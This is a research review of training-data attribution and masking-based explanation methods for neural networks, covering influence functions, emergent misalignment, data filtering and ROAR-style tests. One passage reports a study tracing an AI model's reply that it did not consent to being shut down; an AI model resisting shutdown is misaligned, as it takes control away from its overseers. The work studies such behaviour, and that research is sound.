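In 2024, Chang and colleagues measured separately whether retrieved passages state a fact and whether they influence the model. They searched for passages supporting 5,415 facts with TrackStar and with *BM25*, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They recorded how often a passage that states the fact appeared in the top ten. They also gave the finished eight-billion-parameter model one extra training step on each of the top ten passages and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.

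| Where they searched | Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the right answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41 |
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90 |
| The full training corpus | BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| The full training corpus | TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

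BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the facts, but much worse at finding passages that changed the model's answer. Even Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52 percentage points.

One extra training step is a weak substitute for retraining. It measures how a passage would change the finished model, but a passage from which the model learned a fact early in training may have little effect by that point. The test also favours TrackStar, which ranks passages by comparing gradients, because a training step follows the gradient.

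Many of the passages TrackStar returned were related to the fact without stating it. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of a professor named Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the first name. Other passages were unrelated to the fact. For the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics.

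Success in a small test also may not carry over to a large corpus. Chang and colleagues scored TRAK by its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a supporting sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. TRAK scored 0.401 when it ranked about 300 sentences per fact, but 0.001 when it ranked all 19.6 million.

### Themes and procedures in larger models

In an early study of influence functions on large models, Grosse and colleagues (2023) looked for the pretraining passages behind an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages all shared short strings of words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little or no connection with its meaning. One was about bishops in the American colonies. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared few words with the reply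 but had a similar theme. In one, a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and in another a man struggles to survive in a desert.

They also found that a passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. For the prompt about France, a passage that mentions Paris first and France afterwards would have almost no influence.

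These results suggest that larger models learn from more abstract similarities, but Grosse and colleagues did not check the results by retraining models. They compared their scores with the proximal Bregman response function, which describes small changes to a finished model, and left open how well it captures training. They also searched only part of the corpus, so they probably missed some passages that were more influential than those they found. A reader who already knows the query can also easily find a theme that it shares with a long passage.

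Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to rank five million pretraining documents for 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. A document containing the answer appeared in the top 500 for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which they asked about more obscure facts.

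The answers to the mathematical questions appeared in the top 500 documents for only 7.4% of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's. Instead, the top documents often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line, the larger model's top 100 included code or a formula for calculating slopes. A document also tended to have similar influence on different slope questions, even though their numbers differed. Control questions with similar wording but no calculation mostly lacked this pattern.

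Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned general procedures instead of retrieving stored answers. They found documents containing the answers to individual reasoning steps, but these ranked low in influence. However, the five million documents they ranked were only a sample of the pretraining data, so the most influential ones may have been missing. The researchers tested their ranking method on fine-tuning data by removing examples and fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model again. Its accuracy fell more when they removed top-ranked examples than when they removed random ones. They did not run a similar test for their conclusion about pretraining.

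### Failures where the cause was known

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on most of their tasks, including one where the cause of the model's behavior was known. In that task, the chat model Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of harmful test requests when they fine-tuned it on harmless instructions, and with 90.48% when they added a few harmful examples to the training data. The harmful examples as a group were clearly responsible, so a good method should rank them first when it explains a harmful answer.

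When 20 of 250 training examples were harmful, three influence methods ranked a harmful example first in 0.1% to 7.3% of Llama 2's test cases. One of the methods traced instructions for insider trading to an example about recycling paper. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts, ranked a harmful example first 97.7% of the time. The influence methods did well on some other tasks, such as arithmetic problems, where the top-ranked example involved the same type of calculation at least 94% of the time.

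The simpler method finds texts that the model represents in a similar way, and would do so even if they had never affected training, so its success doesn't show that it measures influence. But the influence methods did fail, because harmless examples alone had almost no effect on compliance. Li and colleagues blame errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertain convergence, and the fact that a change in a model's parameters need not change its behaviour.

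Gradient size may be another cause, since the formula Li and colleagues give does not scale the gradients. When Chang and colleagues searched the full training corpus, scaling every gradient to length one raised the share of facts with a supporting passage in the top ten from 1.5% to 39.3%. Poor results with one version of an influence function therefore don't rule out better results with another.

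### Filtering a property out of the corpus

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues reported a more controlled test. It first establishes which sentences taught a language model a property, and then checks whether influence functions find them:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and filter every sentence that contains it out of the corpus.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus.
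3. Keep only the test cases that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. Rank the training sentences by their influence on the full model's output in these cases, and count how many of the top ten contain the property.

They trained models of the GPT-2 type on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They tested three methods, gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, and used BM25 as a baseline. Each grammatical test case was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and the model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. To isolate the property, they ranked the training sentences by a difference:

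score of z = influence of z on the correct sentence − influence of z on the incorrect sentence

The table shows the share of the top ten that contained the property, for the models with the most training data.

| Property | Example | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in "which" questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | At most 51% | About the same |
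| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | At most 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed texts | "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Across all the training sentences, those with the property usually had a higher average score than those without it. The methods therefore detect something relevant, but often most of the ten highest-ranked sentences lack the property.

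BM25's perfect result on reflexives shows that a method can score 100% on a count of relevant sentences without explaining anything about the model. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the reflexive, so subtracting one BM25 score from the other amounts to little more than a search for the word "himself". BM25 would return the same sentences for a model that had never learned reflexives.

The ranking by difference also requires a matching incorrect sentence, which an investigator may not have. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results for facts, "there" sentences and "which" questions, but it was not enough for reflexives or for words that need a negative.

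### How well the filtering worked

The results depend on evidence that the filtered sentences taught the property. That evidence is strong for words that need a negative, where filtering lowered the largest model's accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. At the two largest model sizes, accuracy fell to about chance or below for every pattern except "there" sentences, some of which the researchers suspect their filter missed. The filter therefore worked least well for "there" sentences, which had the best retrieval result.

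The full model was only 58.7% accurate on "which" questions, so it may have got many of the test cases right by luck. Sindlinger and colleagues call their criterion for learning loose, but they tried other definitions and reached similar conclusions.

Facts were harder to isolate. The researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. If one part was fairly rare, they also removed sentences that mentioned it alone. Among facts with enough support in the corpus, accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points in the mixed texts and 3.2 in Wikipedia. That left 52 facts from the mixed texts and 261 from Wikipedia for the retrieval test. The model trained on the filtered text also got some facts right that the original model had gotten wrong, perhaps because it no longer confused one country's capital with another's.

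Retraining in this experiment confirms that the filtered sentences mattered as a group. It doesn't show that the top ten mattered more than other sentences with the property, or that the sentences without it were irrelevant. Each result comes from a single random seed, and the models are small by current standards.

### Error or discovery

A model can learn a grammatical pattern from sentences that don't contain it, which linguists call *indirect evidence*. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", because both sentences link a masculine pronoun to a boy. Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for each pattern, and found that most of those without the full pattern had a partial match of this kind.

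That is suggestive, but the researchers decided what counted as a partial match after examining the results. A common word like "his" can also appear in many sentences by chance. A better test would compare the retrieved sentences with random ones and measure the effect of removing them.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained small language models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that directly showed it, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained from scratch with the same starting parameters and order of examples. Accuracy on new test pairs fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they deleted random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

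The extra drop appeared for all 15 patterns and all five sets of starting parameters. It was also specific to the pattern, since deleting a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, whereas deleting another pattern's evidence lowered it by 0.3. Deleting the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less than deleting the influential ones. Word matching therefore did worse on this removal test, although it had found every reflexive in the study by Sindlinger and colleagues.

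This is good evidence that sentences without the pattern can be discoveries. Direct examples made up a median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences overall, so a test that counts only direct examples would have treated most of the useful sentences as errors. However, the evidence applies to large groups and doesn't show that any individual sentence is a discovery. The largest drops also tended to be on patterns that the models had barely learned, including one with an accuracy of 31%. For these patterns, deletion may have changed how the models respond to the wording of the test sentences rather than how well they grasp grammar.

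The boundary between direct and indirect evidence also depends on how narrowly researchers define the pattern. Dai and colleagues studied reflexives whose subject contains a relative clause, as in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". They counted "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" as indirect evidence because it has no such clause. In a test of reflexives in general, the same sentence would be direct evidence.

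The results for facts in the experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues are harder to interpret. Of K-FAC's top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model, only 19% mentioned both parts of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. A sentence about Paris that doesn't mention France may still have a real effect by making "Paris" a more likely answer. But 22% of the sentences were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to scaling gradients to length one, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Some of the apparent indirect evidence for facts is therefore probably an artefact of the method. Retraining the model without these sentences could settle the matter, but the researchers did not do this.

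### Attributing a trait instead of an output

Influence functions may also return irrelevant examples because the query is too specific. Suppose a model gives violent advice about revenge and happens to mention identity checks and privacy law. The loss depends on every word of the answer, so examples about legal procedures can score highly even if the investigator cares only about the violence.

*Concept Influence*, which Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, introduced in February, replaces the loss on the answer with the strength of a trait inside the model. A model turns each text into lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, for instance by training a simple classifier to separate malicious answers from ordinary ones. If v is that direction and a(q, θ) are the activations for the query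 q, the strength of the trait is

f(q, θ) = v · a(q, θ)

The rest of the influence function stays the same, so a negative score means that removing the training example would weaken the trait. The standard method linked the answer about revenge to themes such as legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence linked it to themes such as criminality and conspiracy theories.

Kowal and colleagues checked the rankings by retraining. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets that were each half harmless and half bad. Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining made the models less malicious, and removing those ranked highest by Concept Influence reduced malice more than removing those ranked highest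 by standard influence functions. Training only on the top-ranked examples made the models more malicious. With insecure code, it raised the score for malicious behaviour from about 1 to about 10 on a 100-point scale.

The same paper also tests a shortcut that measures how strongly each training example activates the trait, without using gradients. It was about 20 times faster and often worked well, but it sometimes failed completely when the bad data looked unlike the bad behaviour, as with mistakes in school mathematics. On a real dataset of assistant conversations, it gave the best balance of safety and ability. A model trained on the safest 5% of the data matched the ability score of one trained on all of it, and its malice score was 0.8 instead of 2.3.

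Concept Influence achieves this improvement by instead estimating which examples strengthen a trait the researcher chose in advance. It can't explain why the model wrote a particular answer, and if the direction v captures the trait poorly, the scores will measure something else.

### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Emergent misalignment is a favourable case because the bad data are distinctive. Rosser and Lee reported much weaker results for ordinary habits of an AI assistant in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They fine-tuned a partly trained version of the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples. For each habit, they ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. Removing the top-ranked examples generally worked no better than removing random ones, except for refusals of harmful requests.

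One habit was telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained such a phrase, yet removing 10% of the data did not make it less common in the model's answers. Training on programming problems alone brought out most of the habits. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had acquired them before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning then taught it to act as an assistant more consistently. If so, ranking the fine-tuning data could not have revealed their source.

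To check their methods, they also mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, removed the 6,000 that each method ranked highest, and retrained.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Risky advice among the removed examples | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Similar changes in activations during fine-tuning | 67.6% | 6.1% |
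| Classifier trained on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Another language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0% |

EK-FAC removed slightly more of the risky advice than comparing activation changes did, but left twice as many misaligned answers. Some risky examples evidently mattered more than others, so the share of recognisably bad examples doesn't determine the effect of removing them. The reported figures have no margins of error, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

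Influential examples can also be rewritten instead of deleted. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change how often a model admits that a question has no reliable answer. For each of four models with between one and seven billion parameters, they selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the highest influence scores and the 2.5% with the lowest. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers, retraining the model each time.

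Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting them had strong effects in both directions, usually stronger than rewriting random examples. The same contrast appeared in the seven-billion-parameter model's refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the model's scores on one safety test, where higher is safer. Its score without any change to the training examples was 0.841.

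| Change to the selected examples | Examples ranked as most supportive of refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Answers rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Answers rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the top-ranked examples lowered the score, when it should have raised it. Deleting them did less damage than deleting random ones, but rewriting them to discourage refusal halved the score. This rewriting did not always have more effect on top-ranked examples than on random ones. On another safety test, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.334 and 0.346. Rewriting the top-ranked examples to encourage refusal also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

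A rewritten answer contains new information, so its effect can't show that the model learned the behaviour from the original answer. The experiments do show that influence functions can find questions closely related to a behaviour. One highly ranked example was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, which plainly doesn't exist. An engineer who wants to change a model can use such a ranking to decide which examples to rewrite. The weak effects of deleting examples or giving them extra weight matter more to an investigator who wants to know where the behaviour came from, and they give little support to the claim that these examples were its source.

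## Do masking scores show what a model uses, or how it reacts to unfamiliar inputs?

Suppose a grey square over the hospital tag lowers the X-ray classifier's pneumonia probability from 0.90 to 0.30. The classifier could have relied on the tag, but the square itself may have caused part of the fall, because the training images never had a grey square in the corner. Masked inputs are often out-of-distribution, and ordinary training does not make a model respond to them sensibly.

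A simple control is to put the same square over plain background. If the probability also drops to 0.35, the tag explains little of the original fall, but if it stays at 0.90, the tag probably matters. Many published tests use the same idea when they compare an explanation with random masking.

### Crossword puzzles and flatworms

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues measured how badly masks can distort an image classifier's behaviour. They compared two networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so they removed patches by painting them black. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which treats a picture as a set of patches and accepts a smaller set, so they left the removed patches out.

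ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were blacked out. Across many images, blacking out a random half of the patches pushed its predictions towards a few classes such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, they were largely unrelated to what remained. The transformer kept its original predictions much longer, and when it changed its answer, it usually chose something related.

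This affected LIME too. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight replacement colours, and the top-ranked patches agreed between colours hardly more than random selections would. They then deleted the top-ranked patches according to four explanations: ResNet-50's own, one from a ResNet-50 with a different random seed, one from the transformer, and a random one. All four sets of deletions changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate. The transformer's predictions changed fastest when the deletions followed its own explanation, while deletions based on the random explanation or ResNet-50's had little effect.

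The stronger evidence against ResNet-50's LIME scores is that they changed with the masking colour, so a user who happened to choose grey would have received a different explanation from one who chose black. The deletion result doesn't prove that the scores were wrong, because the test can't distinguish a real explanation from a random one.

### A change that the mask did cause

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) itself offers a reply to this worry. For a fixed model, the output clearly changed because part of the input was replaced. Asking what would have happened if masked inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

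Hase and colleagues accept that the mask caused the change in the model's output, but argue that people misread the resulting score. Someone told that a word was "important" expects the score to reflect how the model learned to use that word as evidence. But a model whose training data contained no masked inputs hasn't been taught how to handle them, so its output on them depends heavily on the random seed and the developer's design choices. They call such an explanation *socially misaligned*, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because it conveys a different kind of information than people expect.

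Their example is a model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in the training data. Suppose two training runs both give "good" a score of 0.9, but the first happens to give the mask token 0.5 and the second gives it 0.8. The occlusion score of "good" is then 0.4 for the first model and 0.1 for the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

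Hase and colleagues make a convincing argument about what the scores mean, supported by this example and by general evidence that neural networks vary between training runs. They don't establish how much the problem affects explanations, which they leave to later research. Whether it is a problem also depends on the question. A hospital that plans to stick grey labels over its tags needs to know how its existing classifier reacts to grey labels, however unfamiliar they are, and the masking score measures that.

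### Five ways to remove a word

Some replacements for removed tokens produce stranger inputs than others. Hase and colleagues compared five replacements on two text datasets: SST-2, which has film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, and SNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the input tokens. They removed the same tokens when testing each replacement, so a larger fall in accuracy suggests a stranger input.

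| Replacement | What happens to a removed word | Accuracy with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The network ignores its position | One of the two best |
| Mask token | A special token takes its place | One of the two best |
| Deletion | The remaining words close up | Up to 4.72 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | Zeros replace the numbers that represent it | Up to 10.45 points below the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
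| Averaging | A second model fills the gap with likely words, and the predictions are averaged | Often more than 10 points below the best |

The poor result for averaging is surprising, because averaging is a form of conditional replacement and should produce the most natural text. But accuracy is only a rough measure of how unfamiliar an input is to the model, because the filled-in words may read naturally and still suggest the wrong answer. BERT and RoBERTa were also pretrained on text containing mask tokens, which probably improved the result for mask-token replacement. The ranking may not hold for models trained without them.

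### Tests that mask again

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can't establish whether masking scores are faithful, because these metrics also mask the input. An explanation method can score well on them by selecting masks that make the model respond oddly.

Hase and colleagues searched for such high-scoring explanations directly. They allowed each method about 1,000 passes through a BERT model per explanation. One method, random search, tried random sets of words and kept the one with the best test result. Their own method, *parallel local search*, started from ten random sets, altered each one slightly at every step, and kept the changes that improved the result.

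LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points, but beat it on comprehensiveness in seven of ten. Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search, and it had the best comprehensiveness in nine of ten comparisons. It does well because it optimises the quantity that the test measures, so its scores are evidence of better explanations only if the test is valid.

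To examine that, the researchers trained a second set of models on both complete and masked texts, so that masks would be familiar. The table shows comprehensiveness (higher is better) for the ordinary models, then for those also trained on masked texts.

| Dataset | LIME | Random search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 → 75.3 | 87.4 → 84.6 | 88.0 → 86.2 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 52.0 → 36.3 | 55.8 → 31.6 | 72.8 → 47.8 |
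| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 47.6 → 34.0 | 42.8 → 26.5 | 56.3 → 38.7 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 33.9 → 22.1 | 32.5 → 18.8 | 37.7 → 24.1 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 39.8 → 28.6 | 35.3 → 22.2 | 40.0 → 27.0 |

Every score fell with masked training. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary model's unfamiliarity with masked inputs, which makes it easier to find a set of words that drives its confidence to zero or one. This is plausible, but masked training may also have changed what the models rely on, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. A model trained on masked inputs learns to use whatever evidence is left, so removing its best evidence really does affect its predictions less.

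### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove the strangeness from the test itself. Their method, *ROAR* (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Calculate an explanation for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of each image's pixels with a fixed average colour.
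3. Train new models from scratch on the altered images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare this with the accuracy after replacing random pixels. A good explanation should lower it more.

ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new models trained on such images reached 63.53%. Retraining showed that the remaining pixels still contained most of the useful information, so the original model's drop in accuracy is weak evidence of how much the missing pixels mattered.

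Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless features, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 were gone.

In ROAR tests on three sets of photographs, three common gradient-based methods did no better than random, and usually worse. Hooker and colleagues didn't test any masking methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an experiment on CIFAR-10 that included learned masks, which did well. Integrated gradients, which averages derivatives between a blank image and the real one, did badly, with no drop in accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed. DeepSHAP,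 a fast way of estimating Shapley values for neural networks, did equally badly.

Learned masks may owe their success more to smoothness than to masking. Smoothing the maps from another method made its results similar to those of the learned masks. Removing a solid region takes away information that neighbouring pixels would preserve if the removed pixels were scattered, so ROAR probably favours smooth maps whether or not they are more faithful.

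The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose the X-ray classifier uses only the hospital tag and ignores a line of scanner text that identifies the hospital equally well. A faithful explanation marks the tag as important. ROAR removes the tag and trains a new classifier, which learns to use the text instead, so accuracy stays high and the faithful explanation fails the test.

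Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained model isn't the original, but argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels informed the original model. When accuracy doesn't fall, ROAR doesn't show whether the pixels were useless or other pixels carried the same information. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add that ROAR leaks the correct label. For instance, if an explanation always marks the left lung in pneumonia cases, the retrained model can make the diagnosis from the position of the removed pixels.

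### What negative scores leave behind

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason why ROAR rates well-known methods below random. ROAR removes pixels from the highest score downwards, so pixels with large negative scores survive. These pixels often lie on the object the model is meant to recognise, and the retrained model learns from them.

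A pixel that belongs to the object can have a negative score because classifiers usually convert raw class scores into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose a classifier chooses between "kite" and "bird", with raw scores of 2 and 0 when a wing-shaped edge is missing. The probability of "kite" is then 0.88. With the edge visible, the scores are 3 and 2, and the probability of "kite" falls to 0.73 because the edge raised the score for "bird" more than the score for "kite". An explanation of that probability correctly gives the edge a negative score. If ROAR removes everything except such edges, a new model can still use them to recognise kites.

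Cai and colleagues propose two fixes. The first removes pixels in order of the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. The second keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest, so a good explanation should preserve accuracy. They also retrain only the network's final layer, instead of the whole network, on a tenth of the training images, which is about 100 times faster. This partly answers the objection that ROAR tests a different model, because the layers that extract features from the image don't change.

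In Cai and colleagues' small experiments, ROAR ranked integrated gradients first of three methods on one dataset and last on another. All the versions of the test that keep the top-ranked pixels ranked it first every time. Cai and colleagues count this in favour of the new tests, since theory predicts that integrated gradients should rank first. The argument is partly circular, because such tests are meant to check whether methods perform as theory predicts. Integrated gradients also had an advantage because it used the same blank image that the test used for missing pixels. Hooker and colleagues had already tried keeping pixels and found that this hardly distinguished between methods.

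However, the new tests don't fully confirm the theory. On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues measured accuracy after keeping only the top-ranked pixels and subtracted accuracy after removing them, over a range of cut-offs. Integrated gradients scored 21.5 for ResNet-50 but only 3.3 for a transformer, where it was almost indistinguishable from random. A version that averages over noisy copies of the image scored about 30 for both. All the methods they tested use gradients, so it isn't known how masking scores would do.

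### Networks with a known answer

Another approach is to build a network whose correct explanation is known. Training on artificial data isn't enough, because the network may not learn the intended rule. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the label. It reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the centre. An explanation that marked only the edge would have been correct, but would have looked wrong to anyone who assumed the network had learned the intended rule.

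They therefore set every weight by hand. Their main network counts the pixels of certain colours and reports which colour is the most common. To recognise a colour, it checks the red, green and blue values separately. Each check gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, and the network combines them as

match = max(0, red check + green check + blue check − 2)

The result is 1 only if all three values match. Every foreground pixel therefore counts equally and the background doesn't count, so the researchers know what a correct explanation looks like.

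Occlusion passed the test when it replaced pixels with the true background, a dark grey with the value 20 in each colour channel. It failed when it used black, with the value 0, which a person could barely distinguish from that grey. LIME passed when a recent segmentation model divided the image into superpixels, but failed when one of the older algorithms did. With real photographs, nobody knows the true background value or the right way to divide up the image.

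Zhang and colleagues also built a version of the network that reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. Extra channels respond to any colour the network was not designed for and add random amounts to the totals. The researchers then ranked a set of explanation methods with three masking tests. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the true one.

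| Test | Unpredictable reactions | No such reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion: add the top-ranked pixels to a blank image | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion: remove the top-ranked pixels from the full image | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N: compare summed scores with the effects of removing random sets | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Unfamiliar colours made the insertion test worthless, but it was mediocre even without them, so unfamiliar inputs are not its only problem. Sensitivity-N, which resembles the linear datamodeling score (LDS), did best in both cases. These results show that masking tests can fail badly, but not how often, because Zhang and colleagues chose how erratic the network would be, and counting coloured pixels is much simpler than reading an X-ray.

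### Four masks for a breast scan

In a September 2026 experiment, reported in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen instead used a trained medical model, a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They ranked the patches of 116 test scans with several gradient-based methods, masked the highest-ranked patches first and recorded the model's confidence. Only the mask differed between the four versions of the test.

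The table shows the average area under the confidence curve. A lower area means confidence falls faster, so the explanation is better. The last two columns show the two strongest methods.

| Mask | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, far below any value in the test scans | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White, far above any value in the test scans | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
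| The darkest value in the scan itself | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention mask | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With extreme black, masking random patches lowered the model's confidence almost as fast as masking the patches that the best methods selected. The gap between random selection and the best method was only 0.009. With the attention mask, the gap was 0.176, because masking random patches lowered the model's confidence much less. The test was better at identifying useful explanations when the mask was less unfamiliar to the model.

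Poolpol and colleagues also conclude that the ranking of methods depends on the mask. The evidence for that is weaker for the two best methods, whose margins of error overlap for every mask. The model was right on only 57% of the test scans. That doesn't invalidate the comparison of masks, since an explanation should be faithful to a poor model too, but stronger models may react differently to the masks.

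### Training on masked inputs

The most direct remedy is to make masked inputs familiar by training the model on them. For each text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement for the removed tokens almost stopped mattering. They left out averaging because it would have taken too much computation.

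Masked training also helped image models. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on pictures with half of the patches blacked out. After retraining, many more patches could be removed before the model's predictions changed, and removing the patches that its LIME explanation ranked highest changed its predictions faster than removing random ones.

The explanation now describes the retrained model, which is fine if developers also deploy it. If they keep using the old model, the explanation has the same problem as ROAR.

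Masked training can also make a classifier use inputs it previously ignored. In the example with the tag and the scanner text, the original classifier ignores the text. Masked training includes many X-rays in which only the text is visible, still with the correct label. The text predicts the label, so the classifier learns to use it whenever the tag is missing. A masking score that averages over many combinations of visible inputs, such as a Shapley value, will then give the text some credit. Conditional replacement also gives the text credit, but here the credit is accurate because the new classifier does use the text when the tag is missing.

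### Models designed for masking

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar adapted masked training into a general method for RoBERTa and tested it on 16 text datasets. They left half of each training batch complete and masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in each text in the other half. The models were as accurate on complete texts as models trained without masking, but they needed about twice as many passes through the data.

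When a text is fully masked, the best a model can do is guess the most common label. Ordinary models did worse than that, which means the mask tokens were skewing their predictions, while models with masked training matched it. Madsen and colleagues also ran a statistical test on the networks' internal activations, which can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that an input is familiar. Masked texts passed this test consistently only after masked training.

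They then measured how much faster accuracy fell when they used an explanation to choose which tokens to mask than when they chose tokens at random. The table shows this difference for two datasets.

| Explanation | SST-2 | bAbI-2 (artificial reasoning puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Occlusion | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Search for the best masking order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

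Masking methods did best overall, though integrated gradients did equally well on the puzzles. Some advantage is to be expected, because the test uses the same kind of mask as these methods, and the search directly optimises the test result. The experiment also can't show that masked training made the explanations more faithful, because Madsen and colleagues didn't run the test on ordinary models, where masked inputs would have made it invalid.

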